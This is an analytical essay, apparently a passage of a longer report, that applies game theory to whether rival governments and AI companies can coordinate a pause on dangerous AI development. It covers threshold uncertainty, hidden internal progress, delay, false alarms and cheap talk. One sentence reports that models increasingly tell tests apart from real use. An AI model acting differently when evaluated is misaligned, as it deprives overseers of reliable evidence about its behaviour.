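The argument for restraint weakens if restraint would remove only a small part of the risk, or if slower progress would itself lead to deaths. Many researchers evidently aren't persuaded by it. When AI Impacts asked them which global pace of development over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34 per cent chose a faster pace, 34 per cent a slower one and 29 per cent the current one. Yet half of the survey's respondents saw at least a 10 per cent chance of extinction or something comparable. Agreeing about the danger would not by itself lead these researchers to agree about restraint.

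### What do governments and the public say?

The major powers have officially accepted that people might lose control of AI. In November 2023 the United States, China, the European Union and the United Kingdom signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warns of substantial risks from misuse and from unintended problems of control.

Government documents from 2025 differ in emphasis. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July, requires signatories to assess their most capable models for four risks, including loss of control. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, from September, includes preventing loss of control among its principles. The American AI Action Plan, also from July, says that developers poorly understand how the most advanced systems work, but treats this mainly as an obstacle to using them in defence and other settings where lives are at stake. That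 month, the British government's AI Security Institute announced a £15 million fund for alignment research.

These statements do not show how likely any government thinks a catastrophe is. A government that puts the chance at 1 per cent could sign the same declaration as one that puts it at 30 per cent. A government might also have reasons to misstate its view, for example to slow a rival or reassure investors.

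The American public is more alarmed than the median expert. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites a YouGov survey of 1,770 American adults from October 2025, in which 53 per cent thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* cites an AI Policy Institute survey in which 65 per cent wanted American companies to pace AI development even without an agreement with China. In RAND's model, restraint by one country alone protects nobody. Respondents who favoured pacing may think one country's caution would avert some of the harm, or they may not have considered what China would do next.

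Visible disagreement among experts might weaken such support. In 2014 the political scientists Michaël Aklin and Johannes Urpelainen reported a survey experiment in which even modest dissent among scientists reduced Americans' support for environmental action. The effect may be different for AI, because the public has heard experts disagree about it from the start, whereas dissent on climate change disturbs a strong consensus. The experiment also measured support among citizens, who, unlike governments, don't have to guess whether a rival government will act.

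### What does each side think the other believes?

In the models, a government's decision depends heavily on how worried it thinks its rival is. A survey of experts' views on the danger cannot measure that belief, however good its sample. Measuring it would require officials in Washington to estimate how worried officials in Beijing are, and vice versa.

One question to the LEAP panel asks experts to predict what share of the panel will eventually say that AI progress matched each of several scenarios. A critic writing on the forum page *Introducing LEAP* objects that FRI reports these shares as probabilities. An expert would answer "30 per cent" whether they were 99 per cent or only 51 per cent sure that 30 per cent of the panel will choose the slow scenario. The predicted share is still useful for studying higher-order beliefs, but it concerns colleagues' future verdicts on how fast AI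 has progressed, not a rival's present fear of AI.

For both groups that Rosenberg and colleagues studied, one of the most informative cruxes was whether their own peers would change their minds by 2030, which is a further sign that beliefs about others matter. Rosenberg and colleagues think the most likely reason is that if people they trust changed their minds, that would suggest surprising new evidence. If officials think similarly, a government could become more worried about AI because its allies had become more worried, even if it hadn't seen their evidence. A rival's alarm might have less effect, because the government would have to decide whether the alarm was sincere.

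Public statements may be a poor guide to how far experts and governments disagree. According to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, claims that executives choose their words in the press "to sound sensible" and express fear in private. This is one former employee's account, and people could also exaggerate in public. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind has encouraged people to be suspicious of what she says because an AI company pays her. If Coxon is right, a foreign government that relied on press interviews would underestimate how worried American executives are, and so have less reason to restrain itself.

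## Does it matter what the rivals are unsure about?

Governments that misjudge each other's fear of AI may also be unsure how many companies must pause for a pause to work, how far ahead a rival is, or how much effort it takes to make a system safe. Some of these doubts can ruin joint restraint, while others barely affect it.

### How bad is the harm, and how much restraint is enough?

Climate negotiators face a similar problem if emissions above some threshold would trigger a catastrophe. *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* (Barrett, 2013) finds that cooperation normally collapses when countries are unsure where the threshold lies, but is unaffected by doubt about how bad the catastrophe would be.

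A simplified example with five AI companies shows why. A company loses 3 if it pauses, and every company loses 10 if there is a catastrophe. The catastrophe happens unless enough companies pause. Suppose everyone knows that at least four must pause to prevent it, and four have paused. If one of them resumed, it would gain 3 but lose 10, so the pause is an equilibrium. A general race is also an equilibrium, because a company that paused alone would lose 3 without preventing the catastrophe.

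Suppose the catastrophe costs either 5 or 15, with equal probability. The expected cost is still 10, so companies that care only about expected payoffs behave as before.

Suppose instead that they know the cost but not how many companies must pause, which could be any number from one to five with equal probability. Each extra company that pauses then lowers the chance of catastrophe by 20 percentage points. That is worth 2 to that company, less than the 3 it gives up by pausing, so every company carries on. But each pause would have been worth 10 to the five companies together, so uncertainty about how many must pause has turned a coordination game into a prisoner's dilemma.

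A rough idea of the threshold can be enough to sustain a pause. If the companies knew that the threshold was three, four or five, a company that left a pause by all five would raise the risk by a third. It would lose 3.3 to save 3, so the pause would hold. If the threshold could also be two, the company would lose only 2.5, and the pause would fail.

Barrett's result about harm applies when avoiding the catastrophe is worth much more than it costs. When the net benefit is smaller, treaties typically achieve only modest cuts, even if everyone knows the threshold. An earlier version of the paper, Barrett (2012), adds that how much weight the probability distribution gives to extreme values (whether its tails are thin or fat) makes little difference. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* reports experiments in which the two kinds of doubt had these different effects.

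For AI, the threshold might be a number of companies or an amount of computing power beyond which training becomes dangerous. Research that established how much restraint is enough might therefore help an agreement more than better estimates of how bad a catastrophe would be.

This is consistent with the linear example, where tiny doubts about the danger were enough to cause a race. Those doubts were private, whereas Barrett's countries share theirs, so each knows how the others weigh the harm.

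### Revolts with an uncertain reward

Doubt about the threshold also has a different effect when actors have private evidence. In the regime change game, actors were unsure how easily the action would succeed, but their private evidence led them to a single cutoff.

In Bueno de Mesquita's 2010 model of revolutionary vanguards, people know how many rebels a revolt needs but are unsure how strongly others want a new government. Whatever they learn about that, rebelling alone is never worthwhile, so it is always an equilibrium for nobody to rebel.

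In 2011, the political economists Mehdi Shadmehr and Dan Bernhardt studied a smaller case in which two citizens can overthrow a regime only if both revolt. The regime punishes anyone who revolts alone, and neither citizen knows whether the next regime would be better. AI rivals could be in the same position if they are unsure whether a joint pause would be worth delaying medical and economic progress.

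Let θ be the value of a joint pause to each of two governments, and let μ be what a government loses by pausing alone. Each sees θ with a normally distributed error of standard deviation σ, and every value of θ is equally likely beforehand. Besides the equilibrium in which neither ever pauses, there is one in which each pauses if its reading exceeds

μ − σ/√π.

When μ is 1 and errors are very small, this cutoff is 1. It falls to 0.72 if σ is 0.5, so noisier evidence makes both governments more willing to pause. A joint pause happens only if the rival's evidence is also alarming, which protects each government from acting on its own mistake.

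That protection weakens if the rival pauses too readily. Suppose μ is 0.1 and σ is 1. If the rival pauses at any reading above 0, the government does best to pause at readings above −0.57. If the rival pauses at any reading above −1, the government should demand more evidence and pause only above −0.32. The standard global-game argument assumes that one actor's willingness to pause always encourages the other, so it can't settle a game where it can have the opposite effect. The effect disappears as private errors become small, and it matters only if joint restraint could turn out to be a mistake.

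### How far ahead is the rival?

States may agree about the danger but not know who is winning. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models two states racing to build a dangerous military technology such as advanced AI. Each state has a research capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Each unit of safety reduces the state's performance in the race by one unit. The winner uses the technology, and the winner's safety level is the probability of avoiding a disaster that affects both states.

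Each state values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and its rival's safe victory at 1 − η, where η measures the hostility between the states. Both states know how safety affects the risk. They differ only in what they know about capabilities.

Suppose first that capabilities are public and the better performer always wins. The stronger state then sets its safety level to its lead divided by η, up to a maximum of 1. If η is 0.9, a state with a lead of 0.9 chooses complete safety, one with a lead of 0.45 accepts a 50 per cent chance of disaster, and one with a lead of 0.09 accepts a 90 per cent chance.

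Disclosure can therefore reduce the risk if it shows two states that their capabilities are far apart, or raise it if it shows that they are close. If each state knows only its own capability, a strong state will expect to be ahead and invest in safety, even if its rival is just as strong. A weak state will expect to be behind and cut corners on safety. So secrecy is most dangerous when both states are weak, and openness is most dangerous when they are equally capable.

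Whether openness is safer overall depends on how much a small lead improves a state's chance of winning. When luck plays a large part in the race, cutting corners gains little, even against a close rival, so openness is safer. When a small lead nearly guarantees victory and the states are hostile, openness can be more dangerous. In one of Emery-Xu and colleagues' illustrations, the switch comes at the point where a performance lead of 0.1 gives a 65 per cent chance of winning. They also find that states that don't know even their own capability are at least as safe as states that know only their own.

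The historical evidence that Emery-Xu and colleagues offer is mixed. In 1957 the US Air Force thought the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States began a rapid build-up. By 1961 the United States had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. They suggest that the United States might have held back if the Soviet leadership had backed up its boasts. But the boasts were false, so this case shows the harm of a wrong estimate more than the harm of secrecy. The launch of Sputnik fits the model better, because it revealed a close race and led the United States to speed up a low-priority satellite programme. Even so, a faster satellite programme posed little threat to the world.

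Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider what happens when the loser's work can cause a disaster too. Each state then bears the full competitive disadvantage of its own caution, while the risk depends partly on its rival. When η is 0.9, neither state knows its capability, and both states' choices count equally, safety can fall by up to 45 per cent.

### Seeing the rival's unreleased models

AI companies can hide recent progress because their best models may run internally for months before release. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study how this affects two firms that would both like a slower race. They wrote it after Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for companies to "pace the frontier".

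In the model, each firm can set its speed anywhere from zero to one and change it at any time. Safety research advances at a constant speed g, below one. There is no danger as long as the more advanced firm stays within what safety research can handle. Beyond that point, a disaster that would end both firms' profits can strike at any time. The firms know how great this risk is, and until a lag is added to the model, each can see exactly how far the other has advanced.

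Each firm's profits grow at rate α with its own progress and shrink at rate β with its rival's. If the disaster rate λ is constant once the leader has outrun safety, the results depend on two cutoffs:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not.
- Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

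The lower cutoff is the profit growth that each firm gives up when both slow to the speed of safety research. If the disaster rate is below this, slowing down isn't worth it even when both firms do it. The upper cutoff is what a leading firm gives up by slowing while its rival keeps racing. If the disaster rate is above this, the leader would rather slow down for a while, even though its rival will catch up.

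In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. At a disaster rate of 0.9, permanent pacing is worth 0.40 to each firm and a permanent race is worth 0.345, but neither firm can bring about pacing on its own. Faster safety research, with g raised to 0.75, halves both cutoffs, so racing is no longer an equilibrium at 0.9.

Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that rivals see a model only when its developer deploys it, after a fixed lag. A firm that secretly races during the lag builds a lead that it keeps even if its rival starts racing after finding out. A longer lag allows a larger lead, which increases the temptation to race secretly. The table applies their formulas to the same example, with a constant disaster rate and their discount rate of 3.

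| Disaster rate | Equilibria without a lag | Longest lag at which pacing survives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Racing | Pacing fails at any lag |
| 0.6 | Racing and pacing | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | Racing and pacing | 0.61 |
| 1.2 | Pacing | Pacing survives any lag |

The units of time are arbitrary, but pacing can continue despite a lag seven times as long at a disaster rate of 0.9 as at 0.6. Firms that face a moderate danger therefore need to see each other's internal work much sooner than firms that face a grave one.

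Even at a disaster rate of 1.2, two level firms may still race in the version with a lag, because the faster firm determines the risk and a firm that slows while its rival races doesn't reduce it. Disagreement about the danger, which Fudenberg and Koh don't consider, could also lead both firms to race. If one firm put the disaster rate at 0.4 and the other at 0.9, and each knew the other's view, the first would race and the second would then do better to race too.

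Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, for instance by letting outside evaluators such as METR work inside them. This is consistent with Emery-Xu and colleagues' warning about disclosure, because states in their model choose once and cannot respond to each other. A state can therefore use disclosed information only to judge whether it would gain from cutting corners. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms keep choosing, so a firm that discovers cheating early can respond before its rival has gained much from it.

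Quick detection may even make up for disagreement about the danger. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, of a report on AI chips with built-in compliance checks, give a condition for two powers to keep an agreement:

(value of winning a race) × (1 − chance of catastrophe) × (cheater's chance of winning) < 1.

Keeping the agreement is worth 1 here, and losing a race or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. If winning is worth 1.5 and both powers put the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent, the agreement holds as long as a cheater's chance of winning is below 74 per cent. Aarne and Petrie assume that both powers share one estimate of the danger, but each power could apply the condition using its own estimate. A power that saw no danger would still keep the agreement if cheating gave it less than a 67 per cent chance of winning, because it would be afraid of losing the race. That threshold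 depends heavily on the value of winning. If winning were worth 2, the sceptical power would cheat whenever cheating gave it a better than even chance of winning.

### Is safety hard for everyone, or only for the rival?

Rivals may also disagree about how hard it is to make AI safe. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model developers who buy computing power and divide it between safety and performance. Each developer has its own belief about how much safety a given amount of computing power provides, and each knows what the others believe. A developer counts as safety-conscious if it thinks safety takes a lot of computing power.

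Jensen and colleagues ask which developer an outsider, such as a government or cloud provider, should help with cheaper computing power. Helping the safety-conscious developer is safer if only the winner can cause a disaster and the developers disagree sharply enough. If they disagree less, the same help can reduce safety. The first result does not hold when each developer can cause a disaster independently.

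When developers disagree about how bad a disaster would be, it is, surprisingly, often safer to help the less worried one. Helping the more worried developer puts pressure on its rival, which readily cuts corners to keep up. Helping the less worried developer relieves that pressure, and the more worried one cuts fewer corners in response than its rival would. A country that supplied chips to the more worried developer could therefore increase the danger. Jensen and colleagues checked these patterns by computing equilibria for many combinations of values, so the patterns are not mathematically proven.

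Believing that safety is hard for everyone is very different from believing that it is hard only for the rival. Tan calls the second belief the "Saviour's Trap". In his model, a country decides whether to deploy AGI first or let its rival do so. AGI is worth V to the first country to deploy it safely and nothing to the other. Deployment costs I, and both countries lose D if there is a catastrophe.

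If I is 10 and both countries have a 50 per cent chance of deploying safely, each prefers to go first once V exceeds 20, whatever D is. If D is 50, deployment has a positive expected value only when V exceeds 70. When V is between 20 and 70, a country deploys despite expecting a loss, because it expects to lose more if its rival goes first. Tan calls this range the "suicide region", and it widens as D grows.

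Suppose each country still gives itself a 50 per cent chance of deploying safely but gives its rival only 40 per cent. It then believes that going first lowers the chance of catastrophe by ten percentage points. With D at 50, this belief reduces the V at which it deploys from 20 to 10. With D at 100, it would deploy AGI of any positive value. A country with this belief deploys sooner the more it fears catastrophe, and two countries can each hold it about the other.

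The trap relies on Tan's assumption that the rival will certainly deploy if the first country waits. Suppose instead that the rival deploys with probability ρ, and otherwise nobody does. Waiting then carries a 0.6ρ chance of catastrophe, compared with 0.5 for going first. Fear of catastrophe favours deployment only if ρ is above five sixths. Below that, a larger D makes the country more willing to wait. So a country that distrusted its rival's safety work could still hold back if it had good reason to think the rival would too.

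### Does it matter whether the sceptic is ahead?

In RAND's model the two countries are equally capable. Roussel and colleagues allow one to lead, and consider whether each would pause work on superintelligence or race. A country that pauses can still win, but racing raises its chances. Based on surveys of AI researchers, they assume that a country that wins by racing has a 15 per cent chance of losing control. They measure the harm from lost control, C, against a safe victory worth 1.

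Their formulas give two thresholds for each country. A country above the first pauses if its rival does, and a country above the second pauses even if its rival races. The table shows these thresholds when the loser of the race gets nothing and the outcome is moderately uncertain (W = 1 and σ = 0.2 in their notation). The lead of 0.2 in the table is slightly larger than the 0.15 boost a country gets from racing.

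| Country | Pauses if its rival pauses | Pauses even if its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Either of two level countries | C above 0.76 | C above 2.16 |
| Leader, ahead by 0.2 | At any C | C above 0.70 |
| Laggard, behind by 0.2 | C above 1.57 | C above 3.63 |

When C is between 0.76 and 2.16, two countries that are level are in a coordination game. If one country leads by 0.2, no value of C produces a coordination game. Instead, when C is between 0.70 and 1.57, the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it, which Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion". Above 1.57, both pause.

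Roussel and colleagues give both countries the same C, but we can also compare each country's thresholds with its own estimate of C, as long as each knows the other's estimate. Suppose a worried country puts C at 2 and a sceptical one puts it at 0.8. If the sceptic leads by 0.2, both pause, but if it trails by 0.2, it races while the worried country pauses. Persuading a sceptical laggard may therefore matter more than persuading a sceptical leader, because a leader has less to gain from taking risks.

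These numbers depend on the assumptions. If victory depends less on luck (σ = 0.1), two level countries would join a pause only if C is at least 1.59, and would pause alone only if C is at least 8.86. The paper is a preprint and has not been peer reviewed.

### Private evidence of the danger

Most of these models of AI races assume that all rivals see the danger in the same way.

| Model | What the rivals doubt or dispute | Beliefs about the danger |
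|---|---|---|
| Emery-Xu and colleagues | Each other's capabilities, and in one case their own | Shared |
| Fudenberg and Koh | The rival's recent progress | Shared |
| Aarne and Petrie | Whether the rival is cheating | Shared |
| Roussel and colleagues | Who would win the race | Shared |
| Jensen and colleagues | How hard safety is | Known to differ |
| Tan, main model | Nothing about each other | Shared |
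| Tan, Saviour's Trap | Whose safety work is better | Different, without saying whether each knows the other's view |

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study how firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. They find that above a critical market size, firms race to AGI even though achieving it has a negative expected value for them. In their abstract, they attribute this to market structure and resources and don't mention private evidence about the danger.

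None of the models in the table gives each rival private evidence about the danger, as a global game would. Roussel and colleagues' model could easily be extended to do so. When the countries are level, it has both extremes that the elimination argument needs. Whatever its rival does, a country races if it believes C is below 0.76 and pauses if it believes C is above 2.16.

Carlsson and van Damme's result would therefore apply if each country saw C with a very small private error. With the values in the thresholds table, the risk-dominant choice switches from racing to pausing at C = 1.21. Level countries would pause above 1.21 but race at any C between 0.76 and 1.21, although a joint pause would be an equilibrium in that range if both knew C exactly. RAND's payoffs don't allow such a prediction for high values of C.

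A clear lead would remove most of this effect. With the same values, if one country leads by more than about 0.12, there is no C at which both a joint pause and a joint race are equilibria. Small private doubts about the danger then matter only near the thresholds. In this model, private doubts do the most damage when rivals are nearly level. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that open information about capabilities is also most dangerous when rivals are nearly level.

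## Is it better to act early or to wait for clearer evidence?

In most of the models so far, rivals decide once, using the evidence they have. Real governments and companies can also delay the decision. Evidence about AI may improve in the meantime, but the threat may grow too. For example, a pause might require three companies to cooperate this year but five next year, because more companies could build dangerous systems by then. Eventually, no pause may be enough.

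The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) calls this problem the "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work or that do harm, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to the risks. Rivals must also guess when the others will act.

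### Waiting to see who joins

Letting actors wait can make coordination easier. In *Coordination and delay in global games*, Dasgupta (2007) studies a global game in which each actor can join a risky joint action at once or delay. Those who delay get accurate private information but gain less if the action succeeds. When the errors in the first signals are very small, coordination fails less often than when everyone must choose at the same time.

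*Coordination, Learning, and Delay* (Dasgupta 2001), an earlier version, gives explicit formulas. Actors who delay observe, with a little error, how many others have already joined. Success is worth 1 to an early participant and 1 − k to a late one, and joining costs c either way. If c is 0.3 and everyone must choose at once, actors join when the action needs less than 70 per cent of them, as in the regime change game. If they can delay and k is 0.35, they can carry out an action that needs up to about 79 per cent.

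An actor who waits will learn with near certainty whether the action will succeed, and will join late only if it will. Joining now is worth P − c, where P is the actor's current estimate of the chance of success, and waiting is worth P(1 − k − c). These are equal when P is c/(c + k), or 46 per cent. Without the option to wait, the actor would have joined at 30 per cent, so some actors who would have joined early now wait. When the action only just succeeds, 54 per cent join early. The remaining actors still disagree at that point because of tiny errors in what they learn, but 54 per cent of them join late, which brings the total to 79 per cent.

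The benefit is greatest when the penalty for delay is moderate. If the penalty is close to zero, nearly everyone waits and then faces the original problem. If it is very large, hardly anyone who waits joins later. In the example, the limit falls to 73 per cent when k is either 0.05 or 0.65. The benefit also depends partly on actors choosing their own timing. If an authority assigned half of them to each period, the limit would be only 62 per cent, because the most convinced actors would no longer be the ones who go first.

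Dasgupta, Steiner and Stewart find an even more favourable result for actors who keep learning individually. Those actors coordinate on investment when it is socially efficient, and delays disappear as their signals become precise.

These papers are about investment, so applying them to AI requires some caution. Dasgupta's model assumes that early participants cannot withdraw, that late ones count just as much towards success, and that the number of participants needed stays the same while actors wait. That number could rise if an AI threat grows in the meantime.

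### When more participants are needed later

This example uses invented numbers to show what can happen when more companies must pause for the pause to work. Five AI companies think there is a 50 per cent chance that a danger is real. A company that pauses loses 2.5, but gains 10 if the danger is real and enough companies pause. As in the regime change game, only participants gain, so the example leaves out the temptation to benefit from others' pauses without pausing.

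Three companies are enough for a pause now. If the companies wait, they will have a test that is 90 per cent accurate in showing whether the danger is real, but a pause may then need four or five companies.

Because each company has slight private doubts, an undecided company again treats it as equally likely that zero, one, two, three or four of the others will pause. If a pause needs three of the five companies, at least two of the others must join, which happens in three of these five cases. The undecided company's expected gain from pausing now is therefore 0.5 × 10 × 3/5 = 3. This exceeds the cost of 2.5, so all five companies pause.

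| Decision | Companies needed | Expected gain for an undecided company | Do they pause? | Value of the plan to each company today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 3 | 3.0 | Yes | 2.50 |
| After an alarming test | 3 | 5.4 | Yes | 3.25 |
| After an alarming test | 4 | 3.6 | Yes | 3.25 |
| After an alarming test | 5 | 1.8 | No | 0 |

Waiting is better if a later pause needs three or four companies, because companies that wait avoid most pauses against a danger that isn't real. Waiting is much worse if the pause needs all five, because even when an alarming test makes every company 90 per cent sure of the danger, each is too unsure of the others to act. Even a perfect test would raise the expected gain only to 2, still less than the cost.

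Waiting is also the worse choice if the evidence doesn't improve enough. In this example, the test must be right more than 75 per cent of the time to make waiting worthwhile, even if the number of companies needed stays at three. Evidence about AI may not improve that much. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become harder to test models reliably before release, partly because models more often distinguish tests from real use.

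The danger may also become unstoppable before the test is ready. Suppose a later pause needs four companies, and all of them would see if the danger had become unstoppable. Waiting is then better than pausing now only if a real danger has less than about a 22 per cent chance of becoming unstoppable before the test is ready.

### What waiting saves

If the companies in the example pause now, there is a 50 per cent chance that each gives up 2.5 for nothing. Waiting for the test reduces that chance to 5 per cent. In reality, the loss would include some of the benefits that Bengio and colleagues expect from AI in healthcare, scientific research and education. Slower medical progress could lead to more deaths even if the AI danger turned out to be imaginary.

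Sceptics have a stronger case for waiting. If all five companies put the danger at 20 per cent, a successful pause now would leave each 0.5 worse off on average. Waiting for the test would be worth 1.15 to each if a later pause needed four companies. They would have good reason to wait, and better evidence could still lead them to act.

Delay might also show good faith. Jin, Zhou and Brandenburger (2020) argue in *Coordination via Delay* that a player who waits, instead of immediately taking the option that is safer for itself, signals that it intends to cooperate later. A company that held off on an accelerated project might reassure its rivals in this way if they could see that it could have started one.

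The companies can also compromise by pausing now and ending the pause if the test result is reassuring. Suppose pausing until the result lowers the payoff by 1, and continuing the pause afterwards lowers it by another 1.5. If early action keeps the number of companies needed at three, the temporary pause is worth 2.75. This is better than committing to the full pause now, and it avoids the risk that five companies will be needed later. A pause that ends automatically would also reduce the risk of entrenching a mistaken policy.

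The companies could instead promise now to pause only if the test is alarming. If penalties were strong enough to make every company keep its promise, the plan would be worth 3.25 to companies that put the danger at 50 per cent and 1.15 to those that put it at 20 per cent, even if the pause needed all five companies to work. Both groups could therefore sign it without agreeing on the danger, but they would have to agree beforehand on what counts as an alarming result.

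### After a failed attempt

Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan (2007), in *Dynamic Global Games of Regime Change*, study agents who can try again after a joint action fails. In each period, many agents decide whether to attack a regime, such as a government or a fixed exchange rate. The regime falls if the share attacking is at least θ, which measures the regime's strength. Agents receive more private evidence about θ over time.

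For AI, an attack could correspond to joining a pause, and θ to the share of companies that the pause needs to succeed. After a failed attempt, everyone learns that a pause needs more companies than some had hoped, but nothing new about how dangerous AI is.

If private evidence is accurate enough compared with what everyone believed beforehand, there is only one equilibrium in the first period. After a failed attempt, it is common knowledge that θ lies above some minimum. No actor will then act alone, however encouraging its own evidence, so doing nothing is an equilibrium from then on, and the only one until new evidence arrives. As private evidence accumulates, the earlier failure influences beliefs less, and another attempt may become possible.

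We can apply their formulas to a case where joining costs 0.3 and success is worth 1. The companies start out pessimistic, expecting θ to be about 1.5 with a standard deviation of 1. (A θ above 1 means that even a pause by everyone would fail.) If their private evidence also has an error of 1, the first attempt succeeds only if it needs less than about 34 per cent of them to join. If it needs 50 per cent, it fails, and a second attempt is impossible until the error in their private evidence falls to about 0.23. At 0.22, a second attempt could succeed even if it needed 58 per cent, but none would join if each company expected the others to do nothing.

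Angeletos and colleagues find that quiet periods, in which no attack is possible, can alternate with periods in which a large attack could happen at any time. The quiet lasts longer when private evidence arrives more slowly. Public news can also end it, but the news has to be more encouraging after a failed attempt. If actors can see roughly how many joined that attempt, a large turnout may make them willing to try again at once.

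The result is different if everyone starts out optimistic. Their first attempt is then their most ambitious, because better evidence only makes them more cautious. If it fails, they make no more attempts, so a pause based on exaggerated hopes of participation could waste the best chance of success. But this does not prove that waiting is better, because each period's payoffs in the model are separate and the actors never have to choose between trying now and saving their effort for later.

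### Learning of the danger one after another

Actors may delay even when all of them know about a problem. Abreu and Brunnermeier (2003), in *Bubbles and Crashes*, show this with traders who own an overpriced asset. No one observes when the price first exceeds the asset's true value. Traders discover the overpricing one after another, and none knows whether they found out early or late. The bubble bursts when enough traders have sold, but the price keeps rising until then, so each trader tries to sell just before the crash.

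If the traders discover the bubble at times spread over a long enough period, too few sell to burst it, even long after they all know about it. The bubble then ends only when it reaches its maximum size. If the discoveries are closer together, sales burst it sooner, but it can still last for a substantial time. Abreu and Brunnermeier give the example of Stanley Druckenmiller, a fund manager who kept technology shares he knew were overvalued and then suffered mounting losses. He explained, "We thought it was the eighth inning, and it was the ninth."

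The same staggered learning could prevent common knowledge of an AI danger. Suppose all the leading companies discover a problem privately within a year of the first discovery, and all of them know it takes that long. After one year, every company knows about the problem. But the last to find out can't rule out that it was the first, so it thinks the others may need another year. Only after two years does every company know that all of them know. Each further level of knowledge about what the others know takes another year, and common knowledge requires every level, so the companies never reach it.

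A public event can create common knowledge immediately. In Abreu and Brunnermeier's model, news can have a far larger effect than its information warrants, because it lets traders sell at the same time. A minor AI incident might similarly prompt companies to show restraint together, even if they learned little from it. This resembles the publicity multiplier, but the main effect here is on timing.

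A trader who sells before a bubble bursts avoids the loss, so the fear of being last eventually encourages traders to sell. But a company that stops AI development alone doesn't escape a catastrophe caused by a rival, so it has less reason to stop first, and delay could last longer than in a bubble. Abreu and Brunnermeier point out that the usual global-game method doesn't apply to their model, because traders need others to sell but also compete to sell first.

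For a minor incident to work as a warning, the main rivals need to learn of it together. A company that hides an accident learns from it but can't use that knowledge to coordinate with anyone. The incident channel that the United States and China announced in September 2026 could help, although the Center for AI Safety's *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* reports that the two countries did not agree to slow development. A shared warning would also work better if the rivals had already decided how to respond to it.

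### False alarms

A warning followed by no disaster can weaken the response to the next warning. Suppose a scientific panel warns two governments, and both think the panel is equally likely to be reliable or unreliable. If nobody acts, disaster follows 60 per cent of a reliable panel's warnings and 10 per cent of an unreliable panel's. After the first warning, the governments therefore face a 35 per cent chance of disaster if neither acts.

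If nobody acts on the first warning and no disaster follows, Bayes' rule lowers the probability that the panel is reliable from 50 to 31 per cent. A second warning then implies a 25 per cent chance of disaster. If that is also a false alarm, a third warning implies only an 18 per cent chance, which is below the 20 per cent needed for restraint in the RAND example with a possible loss of 10. Two false alarms would therefore lead both governments to ignore the third warning.

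It is harder to tell whether a warning was a false alarm when governments respond to it with restraint. Suppose both governments hold back after each of the first two warnings and no disaster occurs. One believes that restraint prevented any disaster that was coming, so the outcome gives it no reason to trust the panel less. The other believes that restraint made no difference, so it treats both warnings as false alarms. When the third warning arrives, the first government still estimates a 35 per cent chance of disaster, but the second estimates 18 per cent and accelerates. If the first government expects this, it accelerates too, so the first two pauses rule out a third even though they may have prevented disasters.

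After a well-known false alarm, each government also knows that its rival has lost confidence in the panel. The panel's warnings are then less likely to lead the governments to show restraint, and its reassurances are less likely to stop them from doing so, as is also the case when experts disagree widely.

Evidence gathered during a pause could help the governments agree on whether the pause was necessary. For example, joint tests of the suspended system in isolation might show both governments whether it would have caused harm.

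## Can messages between rivals, or misleading signals from others, change the outcome?

Rivals that doubt each other can promise restraint without giving anything up. In 1990 Aumann argued that such promises are not very persuasive in a coordination game. Each side wants its rival to hold back, whether or not it plans to hold back itself, so a government that intends to race will promise restraint as readily as one that doesn't.

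### How a few committed racers start a race

*Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) models two countries that each decide whether to acquire new weapons. This section applies the model by analogy to governments deciding whether to accelerate AI development. Each government knows how strongly it objects to accelerating, counting the expense and anything else its leaders dislike about a race. It doesn't know how strongly its rival objects, and can't infer this from its own position. The model therefore covers uncertainty about a rival's motives, but not about whether the AI threat is real.

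If both governments hold back, each gets 0. A government that accelerates bears its own cost c and gains μ if its rival holds back. A government that holds back alone loses d. Suppose μ is 0.08, d is 10, and every cost between 0 and 8 is equally likely. Each government then has a 1 per cent chance of having a cost below 0.08, in which case it accelerates whatever its rival does. Any other government would hold back if it were sure that its rival would too.

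It can't be sure, however. If the rival accelerates with probability p, a government does better to accelerate when

c ≤ (1 − p)μ + pd.

When p is 1 per cent, the right-hand side is 0.18, so 2.2 per cent of possible governments accelerate. If governments expect that, 3.8 per cent accelerate. Expecting 3.8 per cent raises the share to 5.7 per cent, and after fourteen rounds of this reasoning all of them accelerate. The two governments are then certain to race, even though there is a 98 per cent chance that neither is committed to racing.

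Baliga and Sjöström show that fear spreads to everyone, however rare the committed racers are, if the "multiplier condition" F(c)d ≥ c holds for every possible cost c. Here F(c) is the share of possible governments with a cost of c or less. The condition fails when governments with low costs are rare enough. If F(c) were (c/8)² in the example, fear would stop spreading almost at once, because a government with a moderate cost would seldom meet a rival more eager to race than itself. Joint restraint would then be possible, though a general race would remain an equilibrium.

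### How costless talk can help

Suppose each government first makes a non-binding public statement, either conciliatory ("dove") or aggressive ("hawk"). Baliga and Sjöström prove that a race would still be certain if the more aggressive governments said "hawk" and the more peaceful ones said "dove". They find a different equilibrium in which the most aggressive and the most peaceful governments say the same thing. The table shows this equilibrium for the example above.

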